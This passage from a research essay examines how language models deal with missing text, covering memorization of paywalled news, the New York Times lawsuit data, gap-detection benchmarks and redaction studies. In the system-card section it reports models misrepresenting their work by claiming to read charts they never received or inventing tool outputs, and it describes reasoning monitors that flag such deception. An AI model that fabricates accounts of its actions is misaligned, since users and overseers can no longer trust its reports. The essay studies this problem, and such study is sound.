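| General model, 0.1 billion parameters | 0.58 | 12 | 0.18 |
| General model, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.88 | 18 | 0.22 |

Even after 60 passes, the continuations matched the article for an average of only 0.87 characters. The larger general model had the same average without being trained specifically on Nikkei articles, so good guessing probably accounts for most of the match. The model therefore made up nearly every continuation. Some may still have been true, because a correct fact in different words scores zero on exact match, and nobody checked them for accuracy.

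The model was also far too small to hold its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and at that rate 117 million parameters hold about 0.23 billion bits. The Nikkei collection has between one and two billion tokens. Each token carries about 4.8 bits that the model can't predict, judging by its loss on articles outside its training data, so storing even a billion tokens would take about 20 times the model's capacity. A current model is thousands of times larger, and its results could be very different. The researchers also generated only one continuation per article, so they would have missed matches the model produces occasionally.

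In these models' training data, every preview was followed by the rest of the article, never by a subscription notice, so the models had no reason to learn to withhold the text after the paywall. They still invented endings, so a model can learn to do this without training on truncated articles.

### The two longest matches

The 48-character match comes from a midday report on the Tokyo stock market. According to the hidden sentence, large investors completed about 6.5 billion yen of "basket trades", in which they buy or sell many shares at once. After 15, 30 and 60 passes, the model wrote the same sentence up to the figure, then gave 39.6, 41.2 and 34.4 billion yen. The similarity score is 0.95, even though the figure is the only news in the sentence and the model got it wrong.

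Ishihara and Takahashi state that the matching pattern occurred only once in the training data. But the pattern reads like a template from a daily market report, and the changing figures suggest that the model had learned the template rather than this particular article. A reader would have trouble spotting the invented figure because it appears in Nikkei's own wording.

The second-longest match is 27 characters. The preview breaks off at "The 26th", and the model correctly adds the name of the United Nations climate conference, COP26, which appeared in many other articles. In the hidden text, the conference agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The model made up a different outcome, that countries would draw up action plans for cutting carbon. So neither of the two longest matches in the sample revealed a fact that only the hidden text contained.

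The stock market example also includes a case of withholding, in which the general model with 1.3 billion parameters immediately produced an end token. The preview ends with a full stop, which the researchers suggest may have caused this. All nine models continued after "The 26th". This fits the frequency argument, since texts often end after a full stop and hardly ever after an ordinal number, but it is only one case.

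### Recognising hidden text without reproducing it

A model can retain traces of an article that it doesn't reproduce. Ishihara and Takahashi looked for such traces with a score based on the probabilities the model gives to some of an article's words. They tested whether the score could separate 1,000 training articles from 1,000 articles published in January 2023, after training. The 60-pass model's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, with 32 words of each article, and 0.60 with 128 words. The effect is weak, and the dates may explain part of it. News from 2023 mentions people and events that were absent in 2021, so it may be less predictable to a model whether or not that model was trained on the older articles.

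Technical books from O'Reilly Media allow a similar comparison, because part of each book is free to read and the rest is paywalled. In 2025, researchers tested OpenAI's models on 34 of these books with multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a paragraph from a book and three paraphrases of it, and the model had to pick the original. The researchers then measured how well the answers separated books that could have been in the training data from books published too late to be included.

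| Model | AUROC, free previews | AUROC, paywalled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The older model recognised the free text slightly better, as one would expect if it had trained mostly on public pages. GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text much better, which suggests that its training data included the full books.

These tests have the same problem with dates as the Nikkei test. Newer books cover newer software, and a model may be worse at choosing between four versions of a paragraph about an unfamiliar subject. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended at about the same time, and it scored close to chance. This is evidence against a simple date effect, although a smaller model may be worse at using any clue. With only 34 books, a few unusual titles can also shift the result.

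Even if the books were in the training data, the test doesn't show how they got there. The text could have come from a pirated copy or a subscriber's upload as easily as from the publisher's site. The test also can't show what GPT-4o would write after the end of a preview, because the model only had to choose among supplied paragraphs.

### Books that a large model can recite

Some larger models reproduce long texts from their openings. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first half, and calculated the probability that it would write the second half exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to about 87% per token.

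Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984* almost completely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from only the first few words of its first chapter.

This result is the opposite of the Nikkei one, although the tests are similar. Llama 3.1 70B has about 600 times as many parameters as the Nikkei model, and passages of a famous novel recur across the web, which makes a model more likely to copy them. Averages over many works hide such cases. Cooper and colleagues point out that a copyright claim concerns a specific work, so an average rate is of little use in assessing it. Averages could also mislead for teasers, because a model could recite the rest of one much-copied article and invent the rest of a thousand others.

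### How the position of a text affects recall

A model may fail to continue an article it was trained on. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web text and 2% from old books. They repeated some book passages up to 128 times. Each passage filled a whole training sequence of 8,192 tokens.

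In the main test, the model received the first 500 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 500. In a second version of the training data, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with unrelated text, so the repeated part always began in the middle of a sequence. They then prompted the model with the start of the repeated part. The table shows how much the model's output overlapped with the original text. Unrelated texts score about 0.18.

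| Times the model saw the passage | 1B model, from the start of the sequence | 8B model, from the start of the sequence | 8B model, from the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

Recall was best for text at the start of a sequence. After 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model could recite 8,000 tokens without an error from a 50-token prompt for 248 of 500 passages. Recall fell sharply if the prompt came from even slightly further into the passage. Text that always began in the middle of a sequence showed no measurable copying, even after 128 repetitions.

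The model still learned from the repeated text in the middle. Its perplexity on the real continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, which means it assigned the correct words a much higher probability. But it didn't generate a long enough run of them in the right order to produce a match.

This matters for the paywall comparison because a local newspaper's article may appear only once in a deduplicated training set, and the models in this experiment recalled nothing from passages they had seen once. Joining documents end to end also puts most articles partway through a sequence rather than at its start. If the same effect holds there, a model could train on the full library article several times and still fail to continue the teaser correctly. However, real training sets usually have an end-of-text token between documents, and the moved passages had no such boundary. Xu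 and colleagues cite evidence that boundary tokens can trigger recall, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

When recall failed in the main test, the models often repeated themselves rather than inventing convincing text. For passages seen once, only 25% of the tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model's continuations were distinct, compared with about 54% in the books, so a reader would probably notice that something was wrong. When the passages had been moved to the middle, 47% of the tokens were distinct.

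### The exhibits in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known examples of a model filling in newspaper text come from the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that their models had memorized its articles. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal essay on memorization, describes examples from the complaint in which ChatGPT, given the opening of a Times article, produced hundreds of words of the rest with only a few scattered differences.

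A model can't have invented copies of that length. But the copies don't show how a crawler got the text, because OpenAI also had another source of complete articles. It had obtained a research collection with more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

OpenAI called exact copying a "rare bug", according to *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* adds that the newspaper manipulated its prompts to force the copying. Both claims could be right, because the exhibits include only selected successes and don't show how often attempts failed.

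*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) independently tested several leading models on Times articles from before and after their training. The models could reconstruct pieces of the older articles better than those of the newer ones. Any match with the newer articles must come from guesswork or common phrases, so they provide a baseline that the exhibits lack.

The lawsuit has since produced much larger tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, and cover the Times and four other news organisations that have sued.

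| Test | Size | Copying found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim cases |
| Prompts about 710 random articles | Over 68,000 answers | None |
| Prompts designed to force copying, 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' own tests | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of articles |

In the publishers' tests, the models reproduced on average less than 4.4% of each article they copied from. If the articles are of similar length, that is about 0.1% of all the text.

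The count of real conversations mainly reflects what people ask for. Few users paste in the opening of an old article and ask for the rest, so finding 24 cases in 20 million is weak evidence of what the model would do if they did. The result for 710 articles is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the model didn't know the text or had been trained not to recite it. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of news articles, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) mentions a filter that blocks such copies. An assistant may therefore withhold text that it could have recited, for reasons unrelated to teasers.

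The age of the articles also lowers the average. Two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981, according to PPC Land, so many of them have probably never been widely copied online. OpenAI argues that, by the publishers' own analysis, 4.5 million of the 10.8 million articles they list were never in its training data.

The publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of conversations. They accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested. In March 2026, a judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million records from before the filter existed. Both sides have asked the court to rule without a trial on whether the training was lawful. It had not ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,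 against New York Times*.

All these figures measure only copying, which is their main shortcoming for a study of teasers. A refusal, an accurate summary and an invented ending all count as "no copying". OpenAI's 68,000 answers about 710 articles would be useful evidence on confabulation if someone checked them against the articles.

The case may also help show how many captured news articles are complete, which the audits of web text did not establish. The Times and one other publisher seek an immediate ruling only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy. A 150-word teaser of a 900-word article would fall far short, because it contains only 148 of the article's 898 three-word sequences, or 16%. The number of articles that pass would give a minimum for the number of nearly complete articles in the defendants' copies.

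### Training with and without the news sites

None of these comparisons can show whether teasers in the training data caused a model to invent an ending. The Nikkei model was not trained on teasers, the books were complete, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Times teasers its models were trained on.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares models trained on web text with and without the sites that refuse crawlers, and tests them on Times articles. Given the first 256 tokens of an article, models trained without those sites reproduced less of the rest word for word. They also lacked some specific knowledge that the articles would have provided.

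Leaving out whole sites also removes the headlines and names that a paywall would leave in place. The tests measured overlap with the real text and answers to multiple-choice questions, so a model that lost the facts would score much the same whether it began to indicate that it lacked them or began to guess.

Nikkei's collection would suit the missing experiment because it records where the paywall falls in each article. Researchers could train one model on full articles, a second on only the previews, and a third on the previews with a subscription notice after each. They could then test all three on previews of newer articles, where any difference between the models would come from how their training articles ended.

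## How finished models handle incomplete text, in tests and in use

Finished assistants also receive incomplete text in use. A user may paste in the library teaser and ask why the council voted for closure, or a browsing tool may fetch only the part of the article above the paywall. To respond well, the assistant has to detect that the reason is missing and tell the user. It can fail at either step, by overlooking an unmarked gap or by inventing an answer even though the gap is obvious, for example when a user asks about an image but forgets to attach it.

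### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect gaps under easy conditions. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and had to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. A document and its copy together average only 5,000 tokens.

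The score, called F1, falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists a line that is still there. If 30 lines are missing and a model lists 30, 21 of them correct, it scores 70%. The table shows five of the results.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
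| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Extended reasoning raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the document and its copy contained together.

Models find added lines much more easily than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and code changes, at the same rate as in the deletion tests. Three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code, and their scores on deletions were on average 56.9% lower. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program even without the original, while a deletion leaves only ordinary text.

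Marking the gaps helped. The researchers repeated the test with a placeholder at each deletion, either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. These are the average scores:

| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

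Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A deleted line leaves no token to attend to, while a placeholder supplies one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a placeholder also shows where text is missing, which would make the task easier for any reader. Location can't fully explain the result, though, since both placeholders mark the same places and the one in words helped more.

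When the researchers varied the share of deleted lines from none to half, models did worse on documents with fewer deletions. The suggested reason is that a model can copy out a long run of missing lines at once but has to find each scattered gap separately. If so, a model would be more likely to overlook a few names dropped from a court ruling without any marker than a missing page.

These scores are from models of 2025 or earlier. The AbsenceBench website still listed only 14 models in June 2026, led by the same Gemini model. A short program can find every deletion exactly, so an assistant that can run code doesn't need to compare the texts by reading them. Neither method helps with a teaser, because the user has no complete copy to compare it with.

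### Missing facts in medical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions that a simple comparison program can't find. They looked at medical notes drafted from consultations by programs called AI scribes. Companies often check these notes with a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The judge has to work out which facts belong in the note before it can detect that one is missing.

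The main test used 495 pairs, each made up of a complete note and the same note with one error. In 293 pairs the error was a removed fact, and in 202 it was an added or altered one. A judge succeeded if it rated the flawed note lower, and a tie counted as half, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, four with each of these instructions:

| Instruction | Added or altered facts | Removed facts |
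| --- | --- | --- |
| Check that the transcript supports the note | 88–94% | 50–58% |
| Check this, and also look for missing facts | 79–94% | 54–63% |

Scores on omissions were low for the half of the versions that had no instruction to look for missing facts, and adding the instruction raised them only a little.

The best version scored 69% when a fact had been removed completely, 61% when a fragment of it remained, and 53% when the note stated it again elsewhere. Complete removal was hard because real notes repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks, and most of the others failed because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Redacting one mention of a witness in a ruling could easily leave similar traces.

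The judge did even worse when it was given a single note without the complete version for comparison, as it would be in practice. The two yes/no versions that looked for missing facts flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. A related test suggests why instructions alone don't help. The researchers added an instruction to check for completeness to a test using medical texts with wrong statements but no omissions. Detection of the wrong statements rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. The instruction made the judge flag more texts without making it better at telling correct texts from incorrect ones.

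Turning the search for gaps into concrete questions did help. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether the note contains each one. Fox and colleagues built this as a chain of separate steps, and an automatic prompt optimiser produced the same procedure within a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
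| Chain of steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. For comparison with human reviewers, the study cites separate research on AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of errors.

Output limits may account for part of the judges' weakness. The eight versions ran without extended reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. When the researchers reran two of them on a Gemini model whose reasoning they could not switch off, the judge still did far better on added or altered facts (95–96%) than on removed ones (55–68%). However, one version now flagged about 20% of single notes with an omission, with false alarms on at most 3.6% of complete notes. The model and the reasoning changed together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

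An assistant could apply the same method to the library teaser by listing what a report on a council vote normally contains, such as the result, the number of votes and the reason, and checking the teaser for each. But in Fox and colleagues' method, the list comes from the transcript. With only a teaser, the assistant would have to rely on its general knowledge of news reports, and no result here shows how well that works.

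Asking an assistant to supply missing text, rather than just report that it is missing, may also produce additions when the text has no gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models that review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time. When a list was complete, they still proposed about 1.1 additions to it. More capable models were more willing to add answers but no better at finding the missing ones.

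### When a notice matters more than the gap

In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) directly compared marked and silent gaps. The task was to decide from invented patient notes whether the diagnosis came before, after or at about the same time as the start of treatment. Two models could answer or decline: BioClinicalBERT, a small, older model for medical text, and Mistral Small 3.2, a general assistant model with 24 billion parameters.

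To test marked gaps, Andrew added a sentence to the end of some otherwise unchanged notes, stating that the time information needed for the answer was missing. BioClinicalBERT then answered for 3.4% of the notes, down from 100%, and Mistral answered for none, down from 58.9%. Many of these notes probably still contained the order of events, so the models withheld answers they would otherwise have given.

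Mistral created the silent gaps by rewriting notes to remove the order of events without leaving any sign of the change. BioClinicalBERT still answered for all 81 of its test notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. Mistral detected many of the gaps. It answered for 75.6% of the original notes, but for 27.7% of the rewritten notes where neither a search for time words nor a second reading by the same model could recover the order, and those answers were guesses.

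Andrew had trained one version of BioClinicalBERT to decline on notes with the same kinds of notice, so the model could have learned to react to the notice instead of looking for the information. The frequency argument predicts this for any model whose training text marks its gaps consistently. Andrew did not train Mistral this way. Mistral may have treated the notice as accurate, which is reasonable when a document describes its own contents, or it may have learned a similar habit earlier. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

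The notes were synthetic and followed three templates. The same Mistral model edited the notes, checked the edits and answered the questions. If it misjudged an edit when checking it, it may therefore have been unusually likely to misjudge the same edit when answering questions.

If the result carries over to web pages, a notice could mislead an assistant in a way that a silent gap can't. A browsing tool might collect all 900 words of the library article from behind a client-side paywall, along with "Subscribe to continue reading", and the assistant might then report that it can read only the opening. However, Andrew's notice named the exact information that was supposedly missing, and a subscription notice is much vaguer.

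Newer models also respond strongly to whether they are warned about a gap. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models on 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Each model had to check an answer that cited the old standard, using the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs it also received a line from a register of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. For a deleted entry, the line listed the old standard as still in force.

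| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models could usually identify the replacement themselves, but most stopped reporting it when the register had an unmarked gap. In most of these cases, they did not flag any problem with the answer. Changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not help.

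When warned that the register was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of their lost catches, although Claude's change could be due to chance. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. Where catches came back, so did false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The warning made the models rely more on their own reading of the texts, even when it was wrong.

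This gap was in a reference list, not a document, so it is more like the missing correction notices in a news archive than the missing text after a teaser. But it shows that even models released long after those in AbsenceBench can treat the lack of any mention in a source as evidence that nothing is missing.

### Redacted names and dates

Redaction usually leaves a visible placeholder, so the main question is how a model responds to it. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B on standard test questions after a program had replaced names, places, dates and similar details with placeholders. Newer models have long since overtaken all three.

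The clearest results come from puzzles in which several people swap objects and the model has to identify who ends up with which one. Replacing every name with the same placeholder usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. The last column gives the score for guessing at random among the objects.

| Puzzle | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five objects, original | 100% | 98.4% | 27.6% | 20% |
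| Five objects, redacted | 8.8% | 4% | 18% | 20% |
| Seven objects, original | 100% | 99.6% | 22.8% | 14% |
| Seven objects, redacted | 4.8% | 0% | 12.8% | 14% |

On the redacted puzzles, Mistral scored about as well as a random guesser, while Claude and GPT-4o scored far below chance. A model that always guesses should not do that badly, so Claude and GPT-4o probably declined to answer most of the time. The responses that Pal and colleagues print support this. Claude and GPT-4o pointed out the missing information and gave no answer, while Mistral assigned a different value to each name placeholder and reasoned from those invented values.

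These puzzles give no credit for declining to answer, like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. GPT-4o's 0% on an impossible puzzle therefore looks like total failure, while Mistral scores higher by guessing. On one set of logic puzzles, Mistral scored slightly higher after redaction (26.0%) than before it (24.4%).

How much a gap matters also depends on whether the question needs the missing detail. Claude's score on school mathematics problems fell from 96.9% to 44.6% with full redaction, but only to 90.1% when the researchers redacted just names, places and organisations. Redaction had little effect on judging whether a film review was positive, because most of the relevant wording remained.

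The study also includes a small test of whether training on redacted text prepares a model for it. BART, an older model, scored 57.7% on questions about redacted passages after fine-tuning on redacted text and 60.2% after fine-tuning on the originals. GPT-2 scored 48.7% either way. Training on redacted text gave neither model an advantage on this task, though it did help on some others, such as recognising duplicate questions.

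The results don't show why Mistral invented values and the others declined. Mistral 7B was probably much smaller than the other two, and its developers trained it differently after pretraining. All three models were first given worked examples from the unredacted questions, each ending in an answer. This may have encouraged guessing, but it can't by itself explain why only one model guessed consistently.

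### Missing images, attachments and search results

Developers test how models handle a more obvious gap, where the whole source is missing. They report the results in system cards, documents about a model's training and safety that they publish when they release the model.

In 2025, OpenAI asked GPT-5 questions about charts after removing every chart. In a second test, the questions required web browsing but the browsing tool did not work, and in a third, the programming task was impossible to complete. The table gives the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. This can include claiming to have read a figure from a chart that the model never received.

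| Test | o3, an earlier model | GPT-5 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing chart | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Obstructed programming task | 47% | 17% |

The improvement followed training on this problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. In some tasks, the browsing tool was disabled or returned errors. Others lacked something essential, such as the image that a question asked about.

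GPT-5's answers to missing charts are therefore good evidence that rewards can teach a model to admit that something is missing instead of inventing it, but weaker evidence about gaps the training did not cover. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or unanswerable, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. That gain is much smaller than the one on missing charts, and a question about the library teaser looks more like the AbstentionBench questions than the chart ones.

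The next versions did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, reports that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to invent answers about missing images, partly because of strict output instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that instruction and also explain that it has no image, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. The same conflict could arise if a company used an assistant to fill in a spreadsheet of council decisions with a compulsory column for the reason, and the teaser gave no reason.

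OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related trade-off in conversations about health. GPT-5.4 asked users for much less additional information than GPT-5.2 did, which made it more precise when the user had already given enough detail but weaker when something might be missing. Its overall score on the main criteria that doctors had agreed on still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so that score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

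Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) introduces Claude Mythos Preview, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the prompts referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. In the other, the task needed a tool the model did not have, such as one for reading a file or querying a database.

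Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of the 500 prompts with missing material and invented it on the other 31 or so. On prompts that needed a missing tool, it succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for the later Opus 4.6. The older models often made up a command and its result, as if a real computer had run it. Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and suggested another approach.

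Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a test that gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool. A model failed if its final reply did not mention the lack of a working tool. With maximum reasoning, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI left out of the test the standard instructions its products use to discourage such replies, so ChatGPT users probably see fewer failures.

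Developers also have to decide how much a model should fill in. OpenAI says on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits before making consequential decisions. Some invention is therefore intended. An assistant drafting an invitation may assume a start time and tell the user it has done so, but it should not guess the cost of repairs when summarising a news report.

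Developers chose the conditions in all these tests because models tend to fail in them, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated the rate of deception in ordinary use with a program that checks the reasoning a model writes before its reply. In a representative set of conversations, the program flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 1.6%, based on conversations from before its release. These percentages cover every kind of deception, including false reports of finished work, so invented accounts of missing text must be rarer.

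A server-side paywall gives the model a less obvious sign that text is missing than these tests do. In the tests, a broken browsing tool returns an error and a missing attachment leaves nothing, whereas a paywall returns a normal page with a headline, a few true sentences and perhaps a notice. With no error message to stop it, the assistant can write a summary that begins accurately and continues with invented reasons. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic described here don't measure how often this happens, and a model that handles missing charts well may still handle half an article badly.

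### Separating web text from other causes

Web text could explain some of these inventions. When extraction software turns a page into plain text, it drops the images but may keep the paragraphs that discuss them. A model trained on many such pages practises describing charts it can't see, which is close to what o3 did in OpenAI's test. Programming guides often print a command followed immediately by its result, so a model that continues this kind of text would write both, as the older Claude models did.

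These explanations fit the frequency argument, but none of these studies tested them by changing the training pages. OpenAI says a model might learn deception in pretraining, from deceptive text, or in reinforcement learning, where a confident wrong answer can fool an imperfect grader and earn a high reward. The GPT-5 results show that rewards strongly affect the behaviour, but not where it came from. Training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin, and GPT-5 may differ from o3 in its pretraining.

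GPT-5.2 invented more answers partly because some prompts allowed only an answer, which is a problem with the prompts rather than with web pages. Tool training may also have contributed to the made-up results. If a model nearly always receives a result when it calls a tool in post-training, it gets little practice with calls that return nothing.

Withholding is harder to trace, because several causes can produce the same words. An assistant that ends an article about the library with "Read more" may have copied a teaser, learned that readers reward a hook, run out of space or followed a company's instructions to encourage clicks. A developer could test each of these explanations.

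| Possible cause | What a developer should find |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of web text | The pretrained version also prints the phrase, mostly after openings that resemble news |
| Rewards in post-training | The phrase becomes more common as reward training continues, on many subjects |
| Output limit | Replies stop at about the same length, often mid-sentence, with no end-of-text token |
| Product design | The phrase disappears when the same model runs without the product's instructions |

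The same checks would work for a letter that still contains "[NAME]" or a program with a comment in place of some of the code. An output limit alone is unlikely to explain either, because a reply that hits a limit just stops. The comment could still be an indirect effect of a limit, if developers reward short replies to save computing time. It could also come from tutorials that show only the lines under discussion.

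Furukawa and Oprea's experiment showed that models can produce placeholders by imitating their training text, at least after fine-tuning on scrubbed conversations. When the user of a commercial assistant hasn't supplied a name, a placeholder has a simpler explanation. Leaving "[NAME]" in the draft is better than inventing a recipient, and a developer may well have trained the model to do it. Showing that scrubbed or redacted training text was the cause would require cases where the name was in the prompt and the model still left it out.
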